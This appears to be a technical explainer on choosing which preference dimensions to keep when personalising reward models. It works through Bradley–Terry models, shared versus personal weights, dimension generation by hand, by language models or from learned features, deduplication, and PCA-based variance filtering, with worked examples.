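# Choosing which preference dimensions to keep when learning what users want

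## What is being selected and why it matters

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from their judgments. Its usual data are paired comparisons, in which a person sees two options, such as two chatbot answers to the same question, and picks one. Psychologists have worked with such comparisons since the 1920s, and engineers now use them to build recommender systems and to train the large language models behind chatbots. Their appeal is mostly practical. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out that people often find it far easier to express a preference than to assign calibrated scores.

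A person's choice does not show why they made it. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Anyone can guess that small classes influenced the choice and that Brown's earlier place in the alphabet did not. A statistical model lacks the common sense to make that distinction, and the two universities differ in thousands of ways. Systems that predict choices therefore often describe options along a limited number of dimensions, and somebody has to decide which ones to include.

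### Scores, weights and rewards

A preference dimension is one respect in which options differ and which a user may care about, such as brevity. Some dimensions have names in ordinary language. Others are unnamed directions in a model's representation, the long list of numbers into which a neural network converts a text. Every option has a score on each dimension: how much of it the option has. Every user has a weight on each dimension: how strongly the user cares about it, and in which direction. Multiply each score by the matching weight, add up the products, and the result is the reward, a single number meant to reflect how much user $u$ likes option $y$:

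$$r_u(y) = \sum_k w_{uk}\, s_k(y)$$

A reward model is any model that assigns options such numbers, and much of the work on personalisation uses this linear form. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, write it with weights between −1 and 1, where a negative weight marks dislike and zero marks neutrality. Other systems, such as the one in *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), allow only non-negative weights that add up to one. This restriction changes how many dimensions a system needs. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that a model with one dimension and no negative weights cannot represent a user who dislikes what another user likes. Such a model would need separate dimensions for brevity and length, whereas a model with signed weights can represent both preferences with one.

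People are not perfectly consistent, so the reward should make a choice likely without making it certain. The Bradley–Terry model does this by turning a difference in reward into a probability:

$$P_u(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r_u(a) - r_u(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the probability that user $u$ picks $a$ over $b$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals one half when the rewards are equal. For example, suppose a user has weights of 2 on accuracy, 1 on brevity and 0.5 on warmth. Answer A scores 0.9, 2.0 and 0.5 on the three dimensions, and answer B scores 0.8, 0.5 and 1.5. The rewards are 1.8 + 2.0 + 0.25 = 4.05 for A and 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 2.85 for B. The difference is 1.2, and $\sigma(1.2)$ is about 0.77, so this user picks A about 77% of the time. If the weight on brevity were −1 instead, the difference would be −1.8 and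 the probability of picking A would fall to about 14%.

This formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. A dimension on which two options tie has no influence on the choice between them, however large its weight. The size of a weight also means little without the units of the score, because doubling all the brevity scores and halving the brevity weights leaves every prediction the same. Some versions, including the one in *The Missing Coefficients*, also divide the reward difference by a "temperature", which sets how sharply choices respond to it. Unnamed directions leave even more freedom. Eldagla and colleagues note that one can replace a whole set of directions with mixtures of them and adjust the weights to match without changing any user's rewards. Dropping "the third direction" therefore has no definite meaning until something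 fixes the axes.

Fitting the model means searching for the weights that make the observed choices most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. The usual check is held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on choices not used in fitting.

The Bradley–Terry model can also fail to describe people's preferences. For example, no set of rewards fits someone who reliably picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Pukdee and colleagues prove that in such cases fitting finds the closest available Bradley–Terry model, where pairs that appear more often in the data count more towards closeness. The fitted weights therefore depend partly on which pairs were collected.

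### Three fates for a dimension

A designer can give a candidate dimension a personal weight, fitted to each user, or a shared weight, which is the same for everyone. The designer can also drop the dimension, setting its weight to zero for everyone so that it doesn't affect the reward.

Eldagla and colleagues write each user's weight on a dimension as a shared term plus a personal deviation, $w_{uk} = \bar w_k + \delta_{uk}$. A personal weight keeps both terms, a shared weight sets the deviation to zero, and dropping the dimension sets the sum to zero.

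Now suppose a selector, the rule or trained component that decides which dimensions to keep, outputs $m_k = 1$ for the dimensions it keeps and $m_k = 0$ for the rest. Those ones and zeros can go into two different formulas:

$$\text{selecting for the profile:}\quad r_u(y) = \sum_k (\bar w_k + m_k\,\delta_{uk})\, s_k(y)$$

$$\text{selecting for the objective:}\quad r_u(y) = \sum_k m_k\,(\bar w_k + \delta_{uk})\, s_k(y)$$

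The user profile records what is particular to one person. The objective is the full reward that the system maximises when it picks or writes an answer. Removing a dimension from the profile need not remove it from the objective. Suppose every user puts a weight of 2 on accuracy, and two answers differ only in accuracy, by 0.4. A selector looking for individual differences correctly returns zero for accuracy, because users don't differ on it. In the profile formula, that zero leaves the shared weight in place, and the model predicts that users pick the more accurate answer 69% of the time. In the objective formula, the same zero removes the shared weight, so the prediction falls to 50% and accuracy no longer affects which answer the system picks. Much of the trouble with selecting dimensions comes from deciding what belongs in the profile and then applying that decision to the objective.

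Most writers on personalisation want some weights to stay outside the individual's control. Guan and colleagues propose that ethical principles should set the weights on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while user feedback sets the personal trade-offs within those bounds. Gârbacea (2026) argues for much more personalisation in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, but still keeps universal safety constraints.

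There is some evidence on what happens without such protection. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning and tuned it further on individual users' choices. On two synthetic datasets, the tuned models predicted those users' choices better but did worse on a general benchmark, with losses of up to 20% on safety and reasoning, which the paper calls the "personalization tax". On a third dataset, human judgments of summaries of Reddit posts, both kinds of performance stayed about the same. One plausible mechanism for the losses is that an individual's comparisons contain little information about safety, so tuning on them does not preserve the weight the model previously gave it. These models were neural networks without an explicit list of dimensions, so the result suggests a risk in training only to predict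 individual choices but does not directly test a method for selecting dimensions.

A shared weight can fail when users disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a simple case in which one user prefers a formal answer, another prefers a casual one, and a single reward fitted to both gives the two answers about the same value. If equally many users hold each preference, with weights of +1 and −1 on formality, the best shared weight is zero, which drops the dimension even though nobody decided to. If the groups are unequal, the shared weight favors the majority. In Gârbacea's example, 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, and the model learns to be direct with everyone.

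### Populations, users and requests

A selector can choose one list of dimensions for the whole population, a list for each user, or a list for each request a user makes. With a list for each user, warmth may count for one person and not for another. The list may also need to change between requests, since a law student may care a great deal about citation format in a brief and not at all in a recipe. In symbols, $m_k$ is the selection for the population, $m_{uk}$ for user $u$, and $m_{uk}(x)$ for that user's request $x$.

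People's preferences seem to vary at all of these levels. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish near-universal preferences, such as a friendly and helpful tone, from preferences that belong to a group, an individual or an occasion. Users of a therapy chatbot may all want it to talk like a therapist while they use it, but have little else in common. Guan and colleagues add that a user may want short answers in general but longer ones when the answer is highly professional. The weight on length then depends on the score for professionalism, which the linear reward handles badly. They note that most existing work assumes fixed preferences because the alternative is hard to implement.

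How much evidence a selector has depends heavily on the level. For a population, it can pool everyone's comparisons, while for one user it has whatever that person supplied. For a new request, it has no comparisons yet, only the text of the request and whatever carries over from earlier requests.

### Two kinds of variance

A dimension that "varies a lot" can do so in two unrelated ways. Between-user variance is the variance of users' weights on the dimension, $w_{uk}$, across users. Between-option variance is how much the options in the data differ in their scores on it. For paired comparisons, a convenient measure of between-option variance is the variance of the score difference $s_k(a) - s_k(b)$, which is twice the variance of the scores when the two options are drawn independently from the same pool.

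The UK government's guidance on *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, updated in May 2024, gives the example of buying a family car. Safety matters a great deal to the buyers, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it does little to separate them, and the guidance recommends a low weight for it in that decision. This is a "swing weight", which combines how much a criterion matters with how far the options differ on it. Preference learning works better when it keeps these separate, because the buyers still care just as much about safety when the variance between options is small. If a dangerous car is added to the list, a system that stored only the low swing weight will recommend it too readily. A filter based on variance alone can go wrong in much the same way.

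Between-user variance is hard to measure because people with identical preferences can still disagree. In the Reddit data, Dong and colleagues found at least some disagreement among five annotators on 49% of the pairs. That figure cannot by itself show that the annotators' weights differ at all, because choices are partly random under the Bradley–Terry model. If five people with identical weights each pick A with probability 0.77, as in the pair worked out above, at least one will disagree with the others about 73% of the time. Showing that weights differ requires repeated choices from the same person, or a model that predicts people's choices better when given their identities.

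"User diversity" has yet another meaning in the theory. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) studies systems that learn a shared set of dimensions from many users. He concludes that for total regret (the reward users lose to wrong recommendations) to stay bounded, the users' weight vectors must together span every direction in which an error could change the best response. A dimension can help meet this condition even if every user gives it the same non-zero weight, so that it has no between-user variance. The condition excludes directions that could never change the best response, which is a sensible standard for whether a dimension matters.

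### Reasons to select, and two ways to err

The simplest reason to keep few dimensions is that users supply few comparisons. With ten dimensions and ten comparisons, some set of weights will reproduce every choice exactly, even if the user chose at random, unless the score differences in one comparison are a linear combination of those in the others. An exact fit is therefore no evidence that the weights will predict new choices. Eldagla and colleagues had a median of 225 pairs per user in one dataset, after excluding users with fewer than 50, and roughly a tenth of that per user in another. When they fitted new users' personal deviations from the shared weights using only five pairs each, held-out accuracy was about 1.2 percentage points lower than with the shared weights alone.

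Noise makes the shortage worse. Dong and colleagues think people's consistency in such judgments probably does not exceed 0.9 on survey researchers' reliability scale, and it may be lower when two options barely differ. The evidence on whether personal weights are worth having is correspondingly mixed. Kang cites studies in which personalised methods beat a single shared model and another in which the shared model often did as well or better.

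Legibility is a separate reason to select dimensions, and it would apply even with unlimited data. Wojtowicz and colleagues start from a representation with 4,096 numbers per option, which no user could inspect or correct, and work with 10 or 15 named dimensions. Each named dimension also adds work, because a person or a program has to score the options on it. In their method, a language model does this by comparing pairs of options on one dimension at a time.

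Scarce data can also be handled without selection. Eldagla and colleagues keep every dimension and penalise large weights, which pulls the poorly supported ones towards zero. However, a penalty does not improve legibility or reduce the work of scoring, and the designer must still choose whether to shrink a weight towards a shared value or towards zero.

A selector can err by keeping a dimension that does not matter or by dropping one that does. Keeping a useless dimension makes it easier for the model to fit noise and gives the user another irrelevant line to read. Dropping a dimension that matters leaves the system unable to respond to something the user values, and the remaining dimensions may partly stand in for it. Collecting more comparisons helps only with the first error, because it pushes the weight on a useless dimension towards zero but cannot restore a dimension that has been dropped.

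### An example with 100 users

Suppose a chatbot has 100 users and four candidate preference dimensions. The fourth is a layout that works well with a screen reader, which reads a page aloud for people who cannot see it.

| Preference dimension | Users' weights | Variance of score differences between options |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 for all 100 users | 0.04 |
| Brevity | +1 for 50 users, −1 for 50 users | 4 |
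| Warmth | +0.5 for 50 users, −0.5 for 50 users | 1 |
| Screen-reader-friendly layout | 3 for one user, 0 for 99 users | 0.25 |

The middle column holds the true weights, which a real system would have to estimate. The right-hand column gives the variance of the difference between the two answers in each pair in the data. A variance of 4 for brevity means that two answers typically differ by about 2 units, the square root of 4. For accuracy, they typically differ by about 0.2. The differences average zero because the order of the answers in a pair is arbitrary. Scores on the four dimensions are independent, so a short answer is no more likely than a long one to be warm, accurate or easy for a screen reader to handle.

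## Drawing up the candidate dimensions and removing duplicates

A selector can remove dimensions from the candidate list but cannot add any. If nobody has listed screen-reader-friendly layout, no answer has a score for it, no user can have a weight on it, and the later tests cannot assess it.

In the 100-user example, leaving out layout would matter a great deal to the one user who relies on a screen reader. For that user, layout contributes 3² × 0.25 = 2.25 to the variance of reward differences (the squared weight times the variance of the score differences). Accuracy contributes 0.16, brevity 4 and warmth 0.25. Layout therefore makes up about a third of the total, which a model without it would treat as noise. The other 99 users have no weight on layout, so held-out accuracy averaged over everyone would barely change and the problem would be easy to miss.

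A missing dimension can also distort the weights on the others. The scores in the example are independent, but suppose short answers tended to work better with screen readers. The fitted weight on brevity would then partly reflect the user's need for screen-reader compatibility, and the system would give this user short answers even when the layout of those answers worked badly with a screen reader.

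It makes sense to start with a long list of candidate dimensions, even though extra candidates have drawbacks. Designers can write the list themselves, ask a language model to propose one, or learn features from many users' choices.

### Lists written by hand

Researchers often write lists of preference dimensions by hand to create simulated users whose preferences they know. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) defined seven attributes with two opposite traits each, such as verbose and concise for length. Giving each simulated user two traits produced 84 users. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) used 13 properties that a program can compute from the text, such as its length and number of adverbs, and made each simulated user like or dislike each property.

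These lists were complete because the researchers had built the simulated users from them. A list for real users may be incomplete, and asking people what to include only partly solves the problem because, as Barreto and colleagues point out, people often cannot fully explain why they prefer one behaviour to another. The main advantage of a handwritten list is that a designer who knows that accuracy and accessibility matter can include them whether or not the data would have suggested them.

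### Dimensions proposed by a language model

Wojtowicz and colleagues automate the job with a five-stage pipeline called "weights to words". It takes a collection of options, such as films or chatbot responses, and produces a list of named dimensions.

The pipeline first samples 100 pairs of options from three bands of similarity, so that the pairs include subtle differences as well as obvious ones. It measures similarity by comparing the options' embeddings, which are their representations in a neural network.

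In the second stage, a language model gives five reasons why someone might choose each option in a pair, for about 1,000 reasons in total across all pairs. The model is instructed to imagine a large, diverse group of people and to keep each reason general enough to apply to other pairs. The prompt includes "Values historical authenticity and period detail" as one example of a good reason. This stage uses no real people's choices, so the reasons are the model's guesses about what people care about.

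The model then merges similar reasons into roughly 50 themes, counts how often each one occurs, and condenses the most frequent into a short list of dimensions. Each dimension gets a name and a description of its low and high ends. For films, "emotional depth" runs from minimal character development to rich character development and emotional resonance. Ranking themes by frequency makes rare needs less likely to be included. Screen readers might appear in only one of 1,000 reasons, or in none, and a single mention would probably be lost in the merging.

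The fourth stage scores the options. For each dimension, the model compares two options at a time and judges which has more of it, or whether the difference is negligible. Each option appears in about 30 comparisons. The model judges every pair twice, once in each order, and the pipeline discards judgments that change with the order. A Bradley–Terry model then turns the remaining judgments into scores, as it would turn a person's choices into rewards. The researchers also tried asking the model to rate each option directly from 0 to 5, which is faster, but found that comparisons gave better ratings.

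Finally, the pipeline looks for a direction in the embedding that reproduces the scores. If $\phi(y)$ is the embedding of option $y$, it finds the direction $v_k$ that minimises

$$\sum_y \big(s_k(y) - v_k^\top \phi(y)\big)^2 + \alpha_k \lVert v_k \rVert^2$$

The first term penalises errors in the predicted scores. The second penalises large coefficients, because the researchers had only 50 to 300 options per domain to fit 4,096 coefficients, one for each number in an embedding. Once the pipeline has the direction, it can score a new option by taking the dot product of the option's embedding with the direction, without any more comparisons.

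### How much the named dimensions cover

To evaluate the lists, Wojtowicz and colleagues take the difference between the embeddings of two randomly drawn options and ask how much of its variance the named directions capture:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(V^\top C V)}{\operatorname{tr}(C)}$$

Here $C$ is the covariance matrix of the differences, and the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the named directions. The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, adds up the variance along each direction. Coverage was 15.1% for moral dilemmas, 14.6% for films and 17.2% for wines, but only 6.2% for chatbot responses. The lists had ten dimensions each for dilemmas and films, and 15 each for wines and chatbot responses.

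These figures are better than they look, because ten random directions out of 4,096 would cover only about 0.24% of the variance on average. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions with the most variance, gives the maximum that a list of a given length could cover. By the researchers' measure, the named dimensions reached 47–58% of that maximum in the first three domains and 14% for chatbot responses.

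The researchers call this quantity "choice variance", but it measures variance between the options and doesn't involve anyone's choices. An embedding also records topic, vocabulary and many other things that users may not care about, so a list of dimensions could include everything that matters to users while covering only 6% of the variance, or cover half the variance and miss what matters. In tests with human participants on dilemmas and films, the named dimensions predicted choices about as well as the PCA directions, or better, despite covering less variance. The researchers ran no such test for chatbot responses, and that collection had only 50 texts. If those texts answered different questions, much of the variance would come from their topics.

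### Prompts that leave out shared preferences

The wording of the prompts may matter more than the coverage. The prompt for reasons tells the model to avoid generic quality judgments and gives "It has better acting" as a bad example. The prompt for condensing themes asks for qualities that different people value differently. The resulting 15 dimensions for chatbot responses include conciseness, formality and even sustainability, but not accuracy, honesty or safety.

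Wojtowicz and colleagues also published an alternative prompt that they did not use in their studies. With this prompt, the model skips the reasons and generates dimensions directly from a description of the domain. Each end of a dimension must be something real people actively prefer, and people must disagree about which end they prefer, not just how strongly they care. The prompt instructs the model to reject "any near-universal preference".

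A model that followed this prompt perfectly for the 100 users would keep brevity and warmth, because some users want more of each and others want less. It would reject accuracy, because everyone values it equally. It would also reject screen-reader-friendly layout, because one user wants it, the other 99 are indifferent, and nobody wants a layout that works badly with screen readers.

It is reasonable to leave accuracy out of a user's profile, but not out of the objective. In the weights-to-words method, the preference model uses only the named dimensions, not the rest of the embedding. If a chatbot maximised that model's reward, accuracy would count only as far as its direction overlapped with those on the list. A designer could avoid this by asking for near-universal preferences in a separate prompt and giving them weights shared across users.

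### Features learned from many users' choices

A system can learn features from choices without anyone naming them in advance. In the Reward Features Model of Barreto and colleagues, a neural network turns a request and a response into $d$ numbers, which serve as the scores in the linear reward. The system first trains the network and the weights of all the training raters together, using comparisons labelled with an anonymous ID for each rater. It then freezes the network, so for a new user it only has to fit $d$ weights. This is an ordinary logistic regression and needs far less data than training a network. With ten comparisons from each new simulated user, a version with 32 features predicted around 70% of their choices correctly.

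The rater IDs are important. Barreto and colleagues also trained a network on the pooled comparisons without IDs, then fitted a new user's weights to the features it had learned. This did no better than giving every user the same reward. The 100-user example suggests that this is because opposite preferences on brevity cancel out when pooled, so a brevity feature doesn't help the network predict the comparisons. An accuracy feature does help, because everyone wants accuracy. Pooled training can therefore miss dimensions on which users disagree, which is the opposite of the error made by the prompt that rejects near-universal preferences.

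It also matters who the raters are. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error across the whole population. With $m$ raters giving $n$ comparisons each, and many raters, the bound is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2g}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)}$$

where $g$ depends on how confident one wants to be that the bound holds, $W$ is the average variance of the model's error within a rater, and $B$ is the variance of the average error between raters. More comparisons per rater reduce the part with $W$ but do nothing about the part with $B$. For a fixed total of $N = mn$ comparisons, the expression multiplying $2g$ equals $W/N + B/m$, which is smallest when every comparison comes from a different rater.

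Rare needs are another reason to recruit many people. If one user in 100 needs a screen-reader-friendly layout, a random sample of 100 raters will include no such user about 37% of the time. With 300 raters, the chance falls to about 5%. But the network may not be able to learn a feature from a few comparisons by one or two people. Barreto and colleagues note that designers can add handmade features for agreed goals such as safety and factuality, and the same approach would work for layout.

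PReF, the system built by Shenfeld and colleagues, uses the same linear reward but a different training procedure. Imagine a table with one row per user and one column per pair of responses, where each entry records which response the user chose. The researchers assume that a small number of shared reward functions lie behind the whole table:

$$P = \sigma(\Lambda^\top \Phi)$$

$P$ holds the probability of each choice, $\Lambda$ holds the users' weights, and $\Phi$ holds the differences on the shared functions between the two responses in each pair. PReF first estimates $\Lambda$ and $\Phi$ with singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a table using a few underlying patterns. It then adjusts both to make the observed choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large user weights. Without the initial estimate, results varied much more between training runs.

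A table with one entry per row would be useless here because it would not show which choices go together in the same person. PReF also needs different users to judge the same pairs, which they seldom do in most datasets. To use PRISM, a dataset of preferences from about 1,500 people, Shenfeld and colleagues had to add judgments from language models simulating users. On that data, with 40 comparisons per new user, using more than six shared functions improved results only a little.

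For a new user, PReF also freezes the shared functions and fits only the weights. The researchers tested this on 28 volunteers, using functions learned from the simulated users with seven attributes. After 15 comparisons each, the volunteers preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). Features learned from simulated people can therefore be useful for real people, although a win rate doesn't measure which of the volunteers' preferences the features left out.

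The learned functions have no names, so Shenfeld and colleagues score all the responses on each function, take the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, and ask GPT-4 for a label that describes the contrast. Some of the labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", closely matched the attributes behind the simulated users. This is encouraging, but the test was favourable because those attributes already had obvious names. Another training run could also produce different functions and labels, because mixtures of the original functions can make the same predictions.

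### Names can mislead

A direction may not mean what its name suggests, even when the name was chosen first. Eldagla and colleagues built a library of named concepts by asking a language model to write pairs of responses that differ in one quality, such as confidence. Each concept's direction is the average embedding of the responses high in that quality minus the average embedding of those low in it.

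The researchers did this twice for six concepts, using identical prompts and changing only the model that wrote the text. They compared the two directions for each concept by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. The mean cosine was 0.667. It was above 0.9 for creativity and formatting, and below 0.8 for confidence and fluency. For repetition it was −0.248, so its two directions were partly opposed, even though both sets of text looked correct on inspection.

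The two models apparently wrote about the same concept in consistently different ways. When the researchers split each model's text in half and computed a direction from each half, the cosines between the two halves' directions were between 0.85 and 0.99, so too little data does not explain the disagreement. If a system shows a user the message "you dislike repetition", the message could therefore reflect something about the model that wrote the examples.

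A low cosine between two directions may exaggerate how much they differ in practice, because the options in a dataset vary much more along some directions of the embedding than others. In another test, Eldagla and colleagues split their users into two halves and fitted a shared reward direction to each. The two directions had a cosine of only 0.372, but their scores for held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92. So comparing the scores that two versions of "repetition" give to real options would be a more direct test than comparing their directions.

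The researchers recommend reporting which model wrote the text or averaging the directions from several models. A designer could also ask people to rate how repetitive each option in a sample is, then check that the scores agree with their ratings. This would at least catch a reversed sign before users see the dimension.

### Finding near-duplicates

Long lists, especially those drawn from several sources, tend to contain the same quality under different names, and these duplicates can cause problems in later steps. Suppose a user has a weight of 1 on "brevity", and the list also includes "conciseness", with identical scores. A penalty on squared weights favours splitting the weight into 0.5 and 0.5, because 0.5² + 0.5² is half of 1². If the selector keeps only weights above 0.6, it will drop both, though it would have kept "brevity" if "conciseness" weren't on the list.

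The instruction in the weights-to-words prompt to keep dimensions distinct has mixed success. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure independence as the share of a dimension's variance that a linear formula cannot predict from the other dimensions on the list. Average independence was between 0.84 and 0.90 for dilemmas, films and wines but 0.54 for chatbot responses. "Practicality" scored only 0.38, which is unsurprising because the list also includes "actionability" and "efficiency". The shares of variance covered by each of the 15 directions for chatbot responses add up to about 11%, but together the directions cover only 6% because they overlap.

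Effective rank summarises the overlap in a whole list. Put the concept directions, each of length one, side by side as the columns of a matrix and compute its singular values $\ell_i$, which measure how far the columns spread along a set of perpendicular axes. Divide each by their sum to get proportions $p_i$, and then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Two perpendicular directions have an effective rank of 2, and two identical ones have an effective rank of 1. Two directions with a cosine of 0.98 have singular values of $\sqrt{1.98}$ and $\sqrt{0.02}$, so their effective rank is about 1.36.

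The eleven concepts in the library built by Eldagla and colleagues had an effective rank of only 3.48. The five concepts related to quality had an effective rank of 1.54, and the directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine similarity of 0.98. When the researchers needed distinct concepts to build simulated users, they kept one concept to represent the quality group and added six stylistic ones. The new set of twelve had an effective rank of 5.19.

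Effective rank estimates how many different directions a list contains, but it doesn't show which names to keep or prove that any of them mean the same thing. Most people would distinguish safety from values, and a cosine of 0.98 between them may only mean that this embedding, or the text the model wrote, does not separate them. Merging the two would make it impossible to give safety a protected shared weight while letting users set their own weights on values. It would be better to look for examples that score differently on the two before merging them.

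### Removing objectives without changing the trade-offs

Research on multi-objective optimisation defines redundancy differently. Engineers in this field look for good trade-offs between objectives such as cost and weight, and having many objectives makes the search slow and the results hard to read. Dimo Brockhoff and Eckart Zitzler developed a way to tell which objectives engineers can remove, based on weak dominance. One option weakly dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective.

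Removing an objective removes a condition for dominance, so it can create new cases of dominance but never eliminate existing ones. If it creates none, the objective is redundant for that set of options. Brockhoff and Zitzler also allow a stated error $\delta$: an objective can be removed if, whenever one option dominates another on the remaining objectives, the dominating option is worse by at most $\delta$ on the removed objective.

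Consider four answers, A to D, scored on three objectives where higher is better. Answer E joins them later.

| Answer | Brevity | Detail | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| E (added later) | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Among the first four answers, a briefer answer is always less detailed, so none dominates another. This is still true without the accuracy column, so accuracy is redundant by this test, with an error of zero.

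We now add a fifth answer, E, which is fairly long and not very detailed but is the most accurate. B and C both dominate E on brevity and detail alone, so an optimiser that ignores accuracy could discard it. Neither dominates E once accuracy is included. B is 1 point less accurate than E and C is 4 points less accurate, so removing accuracy now has an error of 4. If E had scored 1.5 on accuracy, B would have dominated it on all three objectives. The only false dominance would have been C over E, with an error of 0.5, so a designer who allowed that much error could still have removed accuracy. An objective that is redundant for one set of options can therefore become important when the set changes.

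Even with only the first four answers, dropping accuracy is risky in preference learning. A user who gives each objective a weight of 1 assigns the answers rewards of 7, 9, 6 and 8 and prefers B, but without accuracy all four get 5. The dominance test only checks that removing an objective doesn't change which answers somebody could reasonably choose, so it can miss a change in which one a particular user would choose.

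Saxena, Deb and colleagues use correlation. They apply PCA to the objective values of options that no other option beats, to find objectives that rise and fall together so that one can represent the group. Across answers A to D, accuracy has a correlation of exactly zero with both brevity and detail, so this approach would keep it. This is closer to the usual idea of a duplicate, although the result also depends on which options are in the data.

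Dominance is also a problem when users disagree about what counts as better. In the 100-user example, the test would need both brevity and length as objectives, as would a model without negative weights. No answer could then dominate another of a different length, so if all the answers differed in length, the test would allow a designer to remove accuracy, warmth and layout all at once. It is safer to use dominance only for dimensions where users agree on which direction is better, and to check that removing one does not change which answers users with plausible weights would choose.

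## Filtering dimensions by variance

Removing duplicates can still leave far too many candidate dimensions, especially when the candidates are unnamed directions in a neural network's representation, which can number in the thousands. One way to shorten the list with little computation is to keep the dimensions with the most variance. This makes sense because a dimension that doesn't vary cannot explain why anyone chose one option over another. But the result depends on whether the filter measures variance between options or between users, and both kinds of filter can discard things that people value.

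### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data points are most spread out. Suppose we measure 1,000 answers by their word count and by how many examples they contain, then rescale both measures to have a variance of 1. Longer answers tend to contain more examples, so the points form a tilted oval on a graph. The first principal component is the long axis of that oval, and the second is the short axis at right angles to it. If the two measures have a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 1.8 along the long axis and 0.2 along the short one, so keeping only the answers' positions on the long axis preserves 90% of the total variance.

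The procedure is the same with thousands of measures. PCA first centres the data by subtracting each measure's average, then computes the covariance matrix $C$, which records how the measures vary together. The first component is the direction $v$ of length one that maximises $v^\top C v$, the variance of the data along $v$. Each later component is the direction with the most variance among those perpendicular to all earlier ones. These directions are eigenvectors of $C$, which means that multiplying one by $C$ only scales it. The scaling factor, called the eigenvalue, is the variance along that direction.

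The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, since the variance along $v$ is the same as along $-v$. PCA might show that answers differ mostly in length, but not whether anyone wants them longer or shorter.

The ranking also depends on units. In the 100-user example, scores on the four dimensions are independent, so the components are the dimensions themselves. Brevity and warmth have variances of 4 and 1 and make up 94.5% of the total, while accuracy comes last with 0.04. If the designer had scored accuracy out of 100 instead of 10, its variance would be 100 times larger and it would tie with brevity for first place, even though the answers and users were the same.

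### Decomposed Reward Models

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, used PCA to turn one reward model into many. The last layer of a reward model, called the reward head, is a vector $w$. The reward is $w^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is the embedding of a request and a response. A head is therefore a direction in the embedding space, and changing the head gives a different reward model with the same underlying network. The researchers obtained their heads from PCA, without further training, and called the resulting models Decomposed Reward Models.

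They begin with about 550,000 pairs of responses in which a person or a GPT model has chosen one and rejected the other. They run both responses through the network and subtract the embedding of the rejected one from that of the chosen one:

$$z_i = \phi(x_i, y_i^{\text{chosen}}) - \phi(x_i, y_i^{\text{rejected}})$$

PCA on these differences gives 2,048 directions for a model based on Gemma-2B and 4,096 for one based on Llama3-8B. In the main experiments, the researchers use 50 directions and their opposites, for a total of 100 heads. They include the opposites because PCA does not determine which end of a direction people prefer.

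The last step is to weight the heads for a new user, using a handful of the user's choices. The method comes from Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*. Each head gets a loss $L_i$, which is lower when the head assigns a higher probability to the choices the user made. The weights are then

$$k_i = \frac{e^{-L_i}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}$$

These weights are never negative and add up to one, so the method needs each head's opposite to represent dislikes. The ratio of a head's weight to that of its opposite is $e^{\bar t}$, where $\bar t$ is the average difference along that direction between the user's chosen and rejected responses. If $\bar t$ is 0.5, the head gets 1.65 times the weight of its opposite. If $\bar t$ is 0, the two weights are equal and the direction cancels out.

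Luo and colleagues' formula averages each head's loss over the user's examples, which limits how far the weights can adapt. Lee and colleagues sum the losses instead, so the weights concentrate on the best heads as examples accumulate. Suppose one head has an average loss of 0.3 and another assigns a probability of one half to every choice, for an average loss of 0.69. With averaged losses, the better head gets about 1.5 times as much weight, whether the user has made five choices or 500. With summed losses, it would get about 7 times as much after five choices.

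### How much of the gain comes from PCA

Luo and colleagues tested the method on five categories of the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) test set, including humour, scientific rigour and user-friendliness. They treated each category as a user and weighted the heads using five examples from it. The table shows the share of choices each set of heads predicted correctly, averaged over the categories. Every set except the single head used the same weighting method.

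| Reward heads | Gemma-2B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One trained head | 0.714 | 0.844 |
| Several trained heads on a shared network | 0.721 | 0.832 |
| Random heads, uniform distribution | 0.848 | 0.823 |
| Random heads, Gaussian distribution | 0.771 | 0.875 |
| Heads from PCA | 0.900 | 0.931 |

The random heads are the most informative comparison because they have nothing to do with variance or preferences. On Gemma-2B, the better random set achieved 72% of the improvement that PCA made over the single head. Most of that improvement therefore came from having many different heads and five examples to weight them with. On Llama3-8B, the better random set achieved only 36% of it. PCA's lead over the better random set was similar on the two models, at 5.2 and 5.6 percentage points.

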